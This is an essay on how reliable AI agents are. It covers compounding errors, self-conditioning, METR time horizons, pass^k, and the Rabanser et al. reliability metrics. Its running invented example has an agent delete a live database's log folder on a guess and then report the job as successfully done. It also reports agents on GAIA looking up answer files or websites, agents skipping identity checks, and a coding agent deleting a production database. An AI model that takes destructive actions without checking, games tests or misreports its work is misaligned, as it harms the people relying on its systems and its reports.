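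## How does one wrong guess spoil a long task?

An agent's wrong guess becomes part of the context that the model uses to choose every later action, whereas a wrong guess in a quiz spoils only one answer. The full-disk alert on db-2 shows how one bad inference can lead to a favorable report about a damaged database.

### From a folder's name to a final report

Suppose the folder that takes up 71% of the disk is named "old_logs". Two years ago, an engineer moved the database's write-ahead log there during a migration, and nobody renamed the folder. The agent's task is to free disk space and report back. This example is invented, but agents have deleted real data on live systems.

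| Step | What the agent does | What it relies on | Check that would have caught the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the largest folders and finds old_logs | An observation | None needed |
| 2 | Concludes that the folder is obsolete | A guess from the name | Look at when the files last changed and which program uses them |
| 3 | Deletes the contents | The guess at step 2 | Ask a person, or move the files to another disk first |
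| 4 | Sees no error message and concludes that all is well | A guess about the database | Test the database and its backup copy |
| 5 | Reports that it removed obsolete logs and fixed the alert | Both guesses, now stated as facts | Compare the report with the record of commands |

At steps 2 and 4, the agent guessed instead of checking. At step 2, a single command would have shown that the newest file had changed a minute earlier, which would be unlikely if the folder were obsolete. At step 4, the agent misread the lack of output. Deletion commands on most servers print nothing when they succeed, so the lack of output showed that the files were gone but not whether anything needed them.

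The agent might also look at the disk again and find that it is now 26% full. This observation is real and matches the instruction, but the disk would be 26% full whether the files were junk or essential. A useful check must give a different result if the guess is wrong.

A check has to happen before step 3 to prevent the damage, since a later check can only reveal it. The database may keep answering queries until it next crashes and tries to read the missing files. If the harness saves the report as a note for later sessions, the next agent will read that the logs in old_logs were obsolete, with no sign that this was a guess.

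### One per cent at a time

Yann LeCun's best-known argument against language models is that errors accumulate over a long output. In a debate in March 2023 he showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive means that each token depends on the ones before it), and PPC Land reports that he repeated the verdict at New York University in September 2025. If each token has a probability $e$ of making a correct result unreachable, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which falls towards zero as $n$ grows.

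The same formula applies to an agent's steps. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the task, the chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 99.99% | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

An agent that is right 99% of the time therefore fails nearly two thirds of 100-step tasks. But suppose it catches and corrects a share $c$ of its errors before they do harm. The chance of success becomes

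$$\big(1-(1-p)(1-c)\big)^n$$

With $p=0.99$ and $c=0.9$, only one step in a thousand causes a permanent error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.37 to about 0.90. That chance still falls exponentially as the number of steps grows, but ten times more slowly.

As Miranda (2026) argues in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, the algebra is correct, but the assumption that errors in a real system are independent and unrecoverable needs testing. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

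For single tokens, the assumption that errors are unrecoverable is too pessimistic, because a model that writes out its reasoning can make a mistake in one line and correct it in the next. Whether an agent's mistake can be undone depends on the action. An engineer can restore an earlier version of a configuration file or restart a service that the agent stopped by mistake. But the engineer can't recall an email to a customer, and can restore deleted files only if a good backup exists. Suppose that 5 of the agent's 100 steps are irreversible, so that the 90% correction rate applies only to the other 95. The chance of success is then $0.99^5\times0.999^{95}$, or about 0.86, and the five irreversible steps account for about a third of the remaining risk of failure.

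Errors in operations aren't independent either, which sometimes helps the operator. If an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average success per step is still 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%, because its errors are concentrated in tasks that it would probably have failed anyway. Errors within one task can also have a common cause, as on db-2, where deleting the folder and writing the false report both follow from the guess at step 2. A common cause affects the correction rate most. If the agent reviews its plan while still believing that old_logs is obsolete, the plan will look fine. The repaired formula depends on checks that don't share the original mistake, and a second look at the same context may not be such a check.

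### When the context contains the model's own errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, first turn LeCun's formula around. If one accepts his assumptions, the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of $s$ is

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement that looks negligible on a test of single steps therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, which is why small gains in accuracy can be worth paying for.

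They then tested the assumptions with a deliberately simple task. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure comes from carrying out steps the model can do. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption that $p$ is constant.

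The decline might have come from the growing context itself or from the models seeing their own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, but models with over 200 billion weights were nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell for all of these models, including the largest. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

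A plausible reason that one mistake leads to more is that the model is trained to predict text, and a column of sums with several mistakes is more likely than a clean one to contain another. Training on other people's text also gives the model little practice at recovering from its own errors.

Self-conditioning can't explain why so few models had an error-free record, because the first mistake had already ended it. It matters when mistakes are recoverable, because an error makes the model less reliable while it is trying to recover. The repaired formula therefore also needs to use a lower $p$ after an error than before one.

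Reasoning removed the effect in the models the team tested for it. Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to think before answering were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Their written reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers, so they presumably worked out the total afresh. Deleting old turns from the context also helped models without such training. Telling a model to recheck its previous total each time worked less well. The Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of context, and the Qwen3 thinking models made new mistakes while checking.

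An agent on a live server can't always start over this way. The dictionary stayed in the context throughout, so a model could ignore every earlier answer and still have all the facts. On db-2 the agent may have only its own note that the files were obsolete, and after step 3 it can no longer inspect them.

The study also suggests how small $e$ can be. When the leading models of 2025 received a long list of words at once and could reason before answering, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 added up 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro added up 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. The decline may still be exponential, but this result weakens the claim that it must be steep enough to rule out useful work.

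More realistic tasks provide rougher evidence. Sinha and colleagues reviewed another team's notes on failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of the failures on a test of general assistance, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a simulated household test resembled self-conditioning. Their criteria were broad and included overlong plans and misjudged progress that stemmed from earlier errors, and they admit that the judgement is subjective. In one shopping run, the agent kept rephrasing its search and paging through irrelevant results, which may just mean that it lacked a better strategy.

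### Systematic or erratic failure

If the agent on db-2 ran ten times from the same starting point, it might delete the folder every time or only three times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this difference by splitting a model's error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. Take a single test that the agent passes with probability $q$. Scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, its average squared error is

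$$\underbrace{1-q}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{(1-q)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Variance makes up a share $q$ of the error. If all ten runs delete the folder, $q$ is 0 and the error is entirely systematic. If three of the ten runs delete it, $q$ is 0.7 and 70% of the error is erratic. A good agent can therefore have a high share, because a high share means that failures occur on tests the agent usually passes.

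The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on probabilities. The erratic share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Long tasks tend to be hard, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. Attempts with more steps than the median had more erratic errors than shorter attempts, although average scores were similar.

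This suggests that long runs go wrong in varied ways, but it doesn't prove that length is the cause. An agent may take more steps because it has already gone wrong. Larger models didn't reliably fix the problem. Within the Qwen3 family, their errors were less erratic on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the erratic share of errors tended to rise with model size, though the trend was noisy.

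Trying several times and combining the answers can reduce erratic errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged $E$ answers from o4-mini to each science question, the variance fell in proportion to $1/E$ while the bias stayed the same. They point out that this is impractical for actions in the world, because usually nobody can reset the world between attempts. An agent could still draft its next command several times before running one, but that would help only with errors that vary between drafts.

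The error on db-2 may well be systematic. If the agent goes wrong because "old_logs" looks so much like junk, most drafts will contain the same mistake and a majority vote will confirm it. The altered riddles and probability puzzles suggest this kind of error, since the models' wrong answers tended to be the famous answer to the original problem. Hägele and colleagues predict that the failures of advanced AI will resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal, but they mostly used standard tests, which weren't built around misleadingly familiar cases, so their prediction doesn't settle how agents fail on them.

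### A half-life for agents

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has the most widely used data on how success falls as tasks get longer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long each of over a hundred tasks takes a human expert, mostly by paying people to do them. They then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

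Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a version of LeCun's formula explains these curves. Suppose that an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in human time. If $T_{50}$ is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

This is the law of radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has one chance in four of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. It follows that

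$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}}=\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx0.32$$

The same calculation puts the 90% horizon at about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon at about a seventieth. Ord reasons that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. If the model were right, it would suggest that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, the ratio was 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise. METR's later figures fit less well:

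| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon that Ord's model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 min | 59 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, old task suite | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 0.09 | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 h 06 min | at least 16 h | at most 0.19 | at least 5 h 09 min |

The figures for single models are noisy. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so only the direction of the mismatch means much for Mythos, and a longer true 50% horizon would widen that mismatch. METR (2026) reports in a note on its modelling assumptions that correcting a mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Even if the full 20% reduction applied to Opus 4.5 and its 80% horizon stayed the same, the ratio would rise only to about 0.12. Other models show the same mismatch. *Measuring AI Ability to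 Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, whereas Ord's model predicts a factor of about three.

So agents fail more of the shorter tasks than one would expect from how well they do on long ones. One explanation is that the risk of failure per minute declines during a task, so an agent that survives the start will probably get through the rest. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter $k$ to Ord's formula:

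$$S(t)=2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

A $k$ of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a lower $k$ gives a declining one. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest, and about 0.37 for people. These estimates persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant rate in February 2026. He remained puzzled by Opus 4.5, whose estimated $k$ was similar to that of other models even though the gap between its two horizons was unusually wide.

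But the data may not show that the failure rate declines within tasks. Ord pointed out in a footnote to his first paper that some tasks are harder per minute than others, and that mixing them would produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the rest. Its 50% horizon is then 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon about 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.15, although its failure rate never changes during any task. Failures on the hard tasks bring the overall success rate below 80% at short task lengths, while success on the easy ones keeps it near 50% at much longer lengths.

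*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that any curve of the kind METR fits could come from such a mixture if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is true of Opus 4.5 and Mythos. No number of additional tasks would show whether the curve does come from a mixture, but repeated attempts at the same task might. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the chance that two separate attempts at a task both succeed equals the chance that one attempt succeeds at a task twice as long with the same failure rate. Double successes would be rarer than this if the failure rate declined during a task, and more common if it rose. The chance of succeeding on all $k$ attempts is called pass^k and is a standard measure of an agent's reliability.

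In METR's data on individual runs, Zhao found no clear evidence of a declining failure rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older data, the results pointed to a rising rate, which would fit with compounding errors. But they could equally mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a task takes a person. The evidence for a rising rate is tentative because it rests on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and it disappeared in the newer data when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, which Zhao then checked.

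METR's own results strongly suggest that tasks of similar length differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone set the odds, GPT-5 would have had about an even chance on nearly all of these tasks. An agent's failures therefore depend heavily on which task it gets, and an agent with a long horizon can still fail a short task such as dealing with old_logs, which might take an engineer ten minutes.

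METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and fitted curves can't replace those measurements. For Opus 4.5, Ord's original model implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a Weibull curve with $k=0.6$, the value Ord says the estimates cluster around, implies about 15 seconds.

Kwa and colleagues also read through failed runs and found that a newer agent was much better than an early GPT-4 agent at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating them, so the correction rate in the repaired formula seems to have risen. Agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information themselves, and both were true on db-2.

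## How reliable are agents on operational tasks when measured?

An airline that hands its refund requests to an agent gains little from knowing that the agent succeeds on 90% of them unless it also knows whether the failures always fall on the same requests. Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of success on every request, while agent B always succeeds on 90% of requests and always fails on the rest. Both average 90%, but they would be very different to work with.

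The usual measure for telling them apart is pass^k, the chance of success on all $k$ attempts, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024 along with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. If $q_i$ is the agent's chance of success on task $i$ and there are $T$ tasks, then

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}q_i^{\,k}$$

| Attempts | A: all succeed | B: all succeed | A: at least one succeeds | B: at least one succeeds |
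|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.99999 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | almost 1 | 0.90 |

The last two columns show pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. By this measure, A is the better agent. Pass@k suits programming tasks with a good test suite, where a developer can generate five attempts and keep one that passes, but not tasks like paying airline refunds, where the first attempt takes effect.

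If an agent's average accuracy is $a$, its pass^k lies between $a^k$ and $a$. It is $a^k$ when the agent is equally likely to pass every task, and $a$ when the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. An agent with an average accuracy of 90% could therefore have a pass^5 anywhere from 0.59 to 0.90, and only repeated runs can narrow the range.

B is easier to use, because the airline can find out which kinds of requests it fails on and send those to people. This only works if staff can recognise such requests when they arrive. Otherwise, people would have to check everything, as they would with A.

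### Twelve measurements of fifteen models

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four dimensions that they found in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. They measure these with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
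| | Types of action | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much survives when data formats and tool names change |
| | Prompt | How much survives when the instruction is reworded |
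| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence separates successes from failures |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm severity | How little harm the violations do |

The February 2026 preprint covered 14 models. The final version, for the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). It includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or any Gemini 4 model.

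Each agent worked on two benchmarks. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer over several turns and has tools to look up bookings, change them and issue refunds. It also receives policies, such as who may cancel which kind of ticket. A program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so an agent that promises a refund but never issues it fails. Another team had found mistakes in 24 of the original 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

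The second benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. People typically answer over 90% of them correctly. GAIA is useful for comparison, but τ-bench is much closer to operations because agents in τ-bench change records that other people rely on.

The researchers ran every task five times under identical conditions. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, deliberate tool failures and altered data formats. They also asked each agent after a task how confident it was that it had succeeded.

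### Five runs of the same task

The preprint's measure of outcome consistency contained a mistake. Let $\hat p$ be the share of a task's $K$ runs that succeed. According to Princeton's *Methodology*, the researchers estimated the variance of the runs and divided it by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. For results that are either 0 or 1, the estimate they used always equals $\frac{K}{K-1}\hat p(1-\hat p)$. Whenever the runs disagreed at all, the score was therefore

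$$1-\frac{K}{K-1}=-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

which their program raised to zero. A task with four successes in five runs got the same score as one with three, and the average over all tasks was just the share of tasks on which every run agreed. Four readers noticed this independently. The corrected score, which the group explains in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, is

$$C=(2\hat p-1)^2=1-4\hat p(1-\hat p)$$

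averaged over tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all runs agree, 0.36 if one run differs from the rest, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. (An even split is impossible with five runs, so an agent whose results were coin flips would average 0.20 instead of 0.)

The older numbers are still informative if read correctly. In *New Paper*, their essay on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%, depending on the model. The score is the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

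Even with the corrected score, an agent can do well by failing every time. The least accurate agent on the tracker solves 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the 0.83 of the agent with the best overall reliability, which solves 74.6%. On Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, the three agents with the highest consistency solve between 20% and 35% of the questions. A company should therefore check accuracy whenever it looks at consistency.

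Together, the two numbers reveal more than either does alone. If $a$ is accuracy and both figures come from the same five runs, the chance of succeeding twice in two attempts at a task is

$$\text{pass}^2=a-\frac{5}{16}(1-C)$$

The subtracted term is the variance from the last section, and dividing it by the total error, $1-a$, gives the erratic share. For the four most accurate agents on the tracker, this works out as follows:

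| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | pass^2 | pass^2 if all tasks were equally risky | Erratic share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 23% |
| Second | 79.1% | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 28% |
| Third | 79.0% | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 19% |
| Fourth | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 21% |

These agents resemble B more than A, since most of their errors recur when they repeat a task. This is a more favourable picture than the study's summary, which stresses that agents able to solve a task often fail to do so consistently. That is also true. The scores imply that between 14% and 30% of tasks had mixed results, depending on the agent and how the runs split, so two customers with the same claim would quite often get different answers.

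The real figures may be worse, because the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could. This removes the random choice of tokens, so the remaining variation comes from causes such as tiny rounding differences in the servers' arithmetic. Rabanser and colleagues accept that they may have overestimated the reliability of agents that work best at a higher temperature. Users can't change the temperature of reasoning models, so these ran at their developers' default settings. This makes it hard to interpret one of the study's more surprising results, that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that larger models may have more ways of solving a task, but several of the larger models also ran with randomness that the small models didn't have.

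Agents used similar types of action from run to run but varied the order more. On the tracker, scores for the mix of actions range from 0.77 to 0.90 and scores for their order from 0.58 to 0.78. Part of this gap comes from the metrics, because two runs with the same actions in a different order get full marks for mix but lose marks for order. A different order is often harmless. For example, an agent can look up the fare rules before or after the booking. On db-2, however, checking what uses the folder only helps if it comes before the deletion. The order score doesn't distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones, so a company would want to know which steps change places.

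### Reworded requests and broken tools

Rewording the instructions reduced agents' accuracy more than tool faults did. For each task, GPT-4o wrote five versions in the style of a real user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. For example, a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". The tracker's four most accurate agents kept 84% to 90% of their original accuracy on reworded tasks, compared with 95% or more with tool faults.

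The drop was larger on GAIA than on τ-bench, where most recent models coped well. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. An airline agent has only a few tools, so it usually calls the right one even if it slightly misreads a request, while an agent that misreads a research question can start an entirely different search.

Failing on a reworded request looks like pattern matching in this report's sense if the new wording means the same as the old. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep all the information when rewording, but they describe filters only for formatting and for versions shorter than ten characters, and none that checks whether the meaning changed. In one example, from a more heavily reworded set, a customer who "would like to depart after 11 AM" becomes one who wants "nothing before 11 AM". This turns a preference into a requirement, since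 the original customer might accept a 10:45 flight at half the price. It is unknown how much of the lost accuracy comes from small changes in meaning like this one.

The other half of the comparison is weaker still, because the faults were mild. In the procedure that Rabanser and colleagues published, each tool call has a 20% chance of hitting a fault. Their software then tries again up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The chance that a call fails for good is therefore

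$$0.2\times0.7\times0.5\times0.3=0.021$$

An agent that makes 20 calls has only about a one in three chance of encountering at least one lasting fault. Nine in ten of those faults are explicit errors, such as a timeout or a refused connection, which are likely to prompt the agent to try again. The other one in ten return incomplete, garbled or empty data.

This is a fair test of everyday network trouble, and agents pass it. But it hardly covers failures like the one on db-2, where no command returned an error. The study also renamed fields and changed date formats, which caused agents little difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues recognise that real systems also change in other ways, for example when a company moves its data to a new database structure.

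### Confidence after the task

After finishing a task, each agent saw the record of its work and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. These ratings have become noticeably better calibrated in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but their discrimination has improved less. In the final version, the researchers report that discrimination has generally risen on τ-bench but has hardly moved on GAIA, where it has fallen in some of the newest models.

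Despite these trends, agents' confidence ratings identified failures better in research than in customer service. Most models could pick out their failures at least modestly well on GAIA, but on τ-bench most gave ratings no more informative than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Every model was also severely overconfident on τ-bench, although newer Claude models were somewhat less so. Discrimination on τ-bench, the more relevant benchmark for operations, has improved, but from a very low starting point.

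The tracker's overall scores show how little the ratings contribute even for accurate agents. The last column of the table below gives the Brier score, $1-a(1-a)$, that an agent with average accuracy $a$ would get by ignoring the task and always stating $a$.

| Agent | Accuracy | Discrimination (chance = 0.50) | Brier score | Brier score for a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
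| Second | 79.1% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Third | 79.0% | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Fourth | 74.6% | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Three of the four agents would have scored higher by giving the same rating every time. The most accurate agent rates its failures nearly the same as its successes, so its ratings are almost useless for deciding which cases a person should review. An airline that wants to share work between an agent and its staff might therefore do better with the fourth agent, even though that agent makes more mistakes.

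The researchers asked agents directly how confident they were because companies that rent these models usually can't see their internal probabilities. A more complex method might measure confidence better. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, objects that self-reported confidence depends on how the question is worded. That is a good reason not to treat the scores as a limit on what the models represent internally, but a company that simply asks its agent whether the job went well should expect similar results.

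### Wrong refunds

Recent models break fewer rules than earlier ones. GPT-4o checked the record of each τ-bench conversation for changes the customer hadn't authorised, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and exceptions that the policy doesn't allow. The most common violation in every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount. On the tracker's combined results, the four most accurate agents each broke at least one rule in 1% to 6% of tasks.

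A violation can occur even when the task succeeds. In one of the paper's invented examples, an agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller gave a booking reference. This does no harm if the caller owns the account, but someone who guessed a reference could use the same shortcut. A test that checks only the final database wouldn't detect the skipped identity check.

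The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average. They calculate it as

$$1-P(\text{violation})\times E[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$$

with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They find that most violations are of low or moderate severity, but this depends on how they convert the ratings. The instructions tell GPT-4o to give exposed personal data or damaged records 6 to 8 points out of 10 and to treat that range as "high". The conversion then counts anything above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium. Only scores above 8 carry full weight, and GPT-4o reserves these for events such as data loss. The PREreview reviewer also points out that judging one model's harm with another requires the second to be a reliable judge, which nobody has established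 here.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics would have given early warning of three well-known incidents, including one in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. They make this argument in hindsight and didn't run the tests on those systems.

### Tests with mistakes in them

A benchmark with wrong answers makes a good agent look unreliable. Accuracy was much higher on the 26 sound airline tasks than on the full set of 50, and predictability improved for nearly every agent. An agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if a faulty answer key marks it wrong. Consistency did not improve in the same way, as expected, because a wrong answer key marks the same correct action as a failure on every run.

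The researchers found that agents in the GAIA tests could reach the correct answers in a file on the test machine, and that some went straight to websites that host the answers. Looking up answers would have raised accuracy. They also found that every question with an Excel spreadsheet failed because a software component was missing, which would have produced failures that looked perfectly consistent. The team fixed these faults before the final version and publishes the changes, which is more than most benchmark authors do. Other benchmarks may have similar faults if nobody has read their records.

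Another problem is that τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about eight percentage points. Running each task five times doesn't make up for having so few. Even if an agent solved all 26 every time, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 11% of similar tasks.

### Has reliability fallen behind?

The study is known for its claim that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. The overall reliability score rose only a little over the 18 months of models in the preprint and the 24 months in the final version. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Princeton reports on the tracker that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

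The overall score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 across the 15 agents, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because two of the components limit how much the overall score rises with accuracy. Robustness is already 0.84 for the worst agent and can't exceed 1. Consistency is high for a weak agent that fails the same tasks every time, and it can fall as the agent improves and begins to pass some of those tasks occasionally. The Brier score has the opposite effect, since it tends to rise with accuracy even when an agent gets no better at judging its own limits.

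I would therefore put more weight on the individual results than on the overall trend, because they don't depend on how the twelve metrics are averaged. Agents that solve four in five tasks still lose a tenth or more of their successes when a request is reworded, and the most accurate of them can barely distinguish its failures from its successes.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be as hard as the one before. They therefore don't believe that agents will be perfectly reliable in about three years, as extending their trend line for reliability would suggest. They also consider whether very high accuracy could make concerns about reliability irrelevant, since an agent that never fails is consistent and predictable whatever its confidence ratings. For unsupervised work with high stakes, they think this would require somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%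 accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it.

Even if an agent were highly reliable, that would be hard to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a company needs to test it on about 3,000 representative tasks without a single failure. For less than one failure in 100,000 tasks (99.999% reliability), it needs about 300,000. Public benchmarks are far too small for this, so the evidence would have to come from the agent's own work record, with people checking the results.

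How reliable an agent must be also depends on who acts on its output. An engineer who reviews an agent's suggestions can tolerate one bad suggestion in ten, at least if reviewing is quicker than doing the work. An agent that runs unattended overnight has no reviewer to catch its mistakes.

### Longer professional tasks

Newer models have scores on work that is longer and more varied than an airline booking. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry, each with an outcome that can be verified. The leading results are:

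| Model | Harness | Pass rate | Score | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | ALE-Claw | 45.9% | 77.4% | 10.2 million |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | Kimi Code | 43.4% | 74.4% | 8.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 43.4% | 71.6% | 21.5 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 42.6% | 73.1% | 5.1 million |

The first-ranked and fourth-ranked models differ by only four tasks, which is well within chance for a test of this size, and each model ran in a different harness. The models differed more in how much text they produced. Claude Opus 5.5 passed one more task than GPT-6 Astra and produced about four times as much text.

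The gap between the score and the pass rate is more interesting than the ranking. The score presumably gives credit for partly completed work. If so, the best agents do about three quarters of what these tasks require but deliver a fully correct result less than half the time. Three quarters of the work may be worth having for a report that somebody will edit, but in a month's accounts, finding the unfinished quarter could take more work than the agent saved.

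These average pass rates don't show how reliable the agents are. A pass rate of 45.9% is compatible with a pass^5 anywhere from 2% to 45.9%. Repeated runs would be just as necessary on tests closer to db-2. These include ITBench, AIOpsLab and OpenRCA, in which agents diagnose faults in computer systems, and Vending-Bench, in which they run a simulated vending-machine business.

### Carelessness, missing information or missing understanding?

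Repeating a task can help show why an agent fails, as well as how often. If an agent gives the correct refund in four runs and the wrong one in the fifth, with the same request and records, it evidently had the information it needed and could use it. In a person, this error would look like carelessness. If the agent succeeds until someone rewords the request without changing its meaning, it is probably relying on surface features.

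A task that the agent fails every time is harder to diagnose. The agent may misunderstand the policy or never look up the decisive record, or the answer key may be wrong. Missing information rarely excuses a failure on τ-bench, because the agent has the policies in its context and can query the database, so not looking something up is a failure of judgement. On a live server, the information an agent needs is often unavailable. For example, nobody may have written down why a folder has its name.

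Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wrong charges and refunds to difficulty with precise calculation. If they are right, a calculator or a fixed rule could easily prevent many of these errors. They didn't sort all failures by cause, and the causes can't be worked out from their scores. For the four most accurate agents, roughly three quarters of the error recurs from run to run. Someone would have to read the records of those runs to find out whether the agents misunderstood the task or never looked at the decisive fact.

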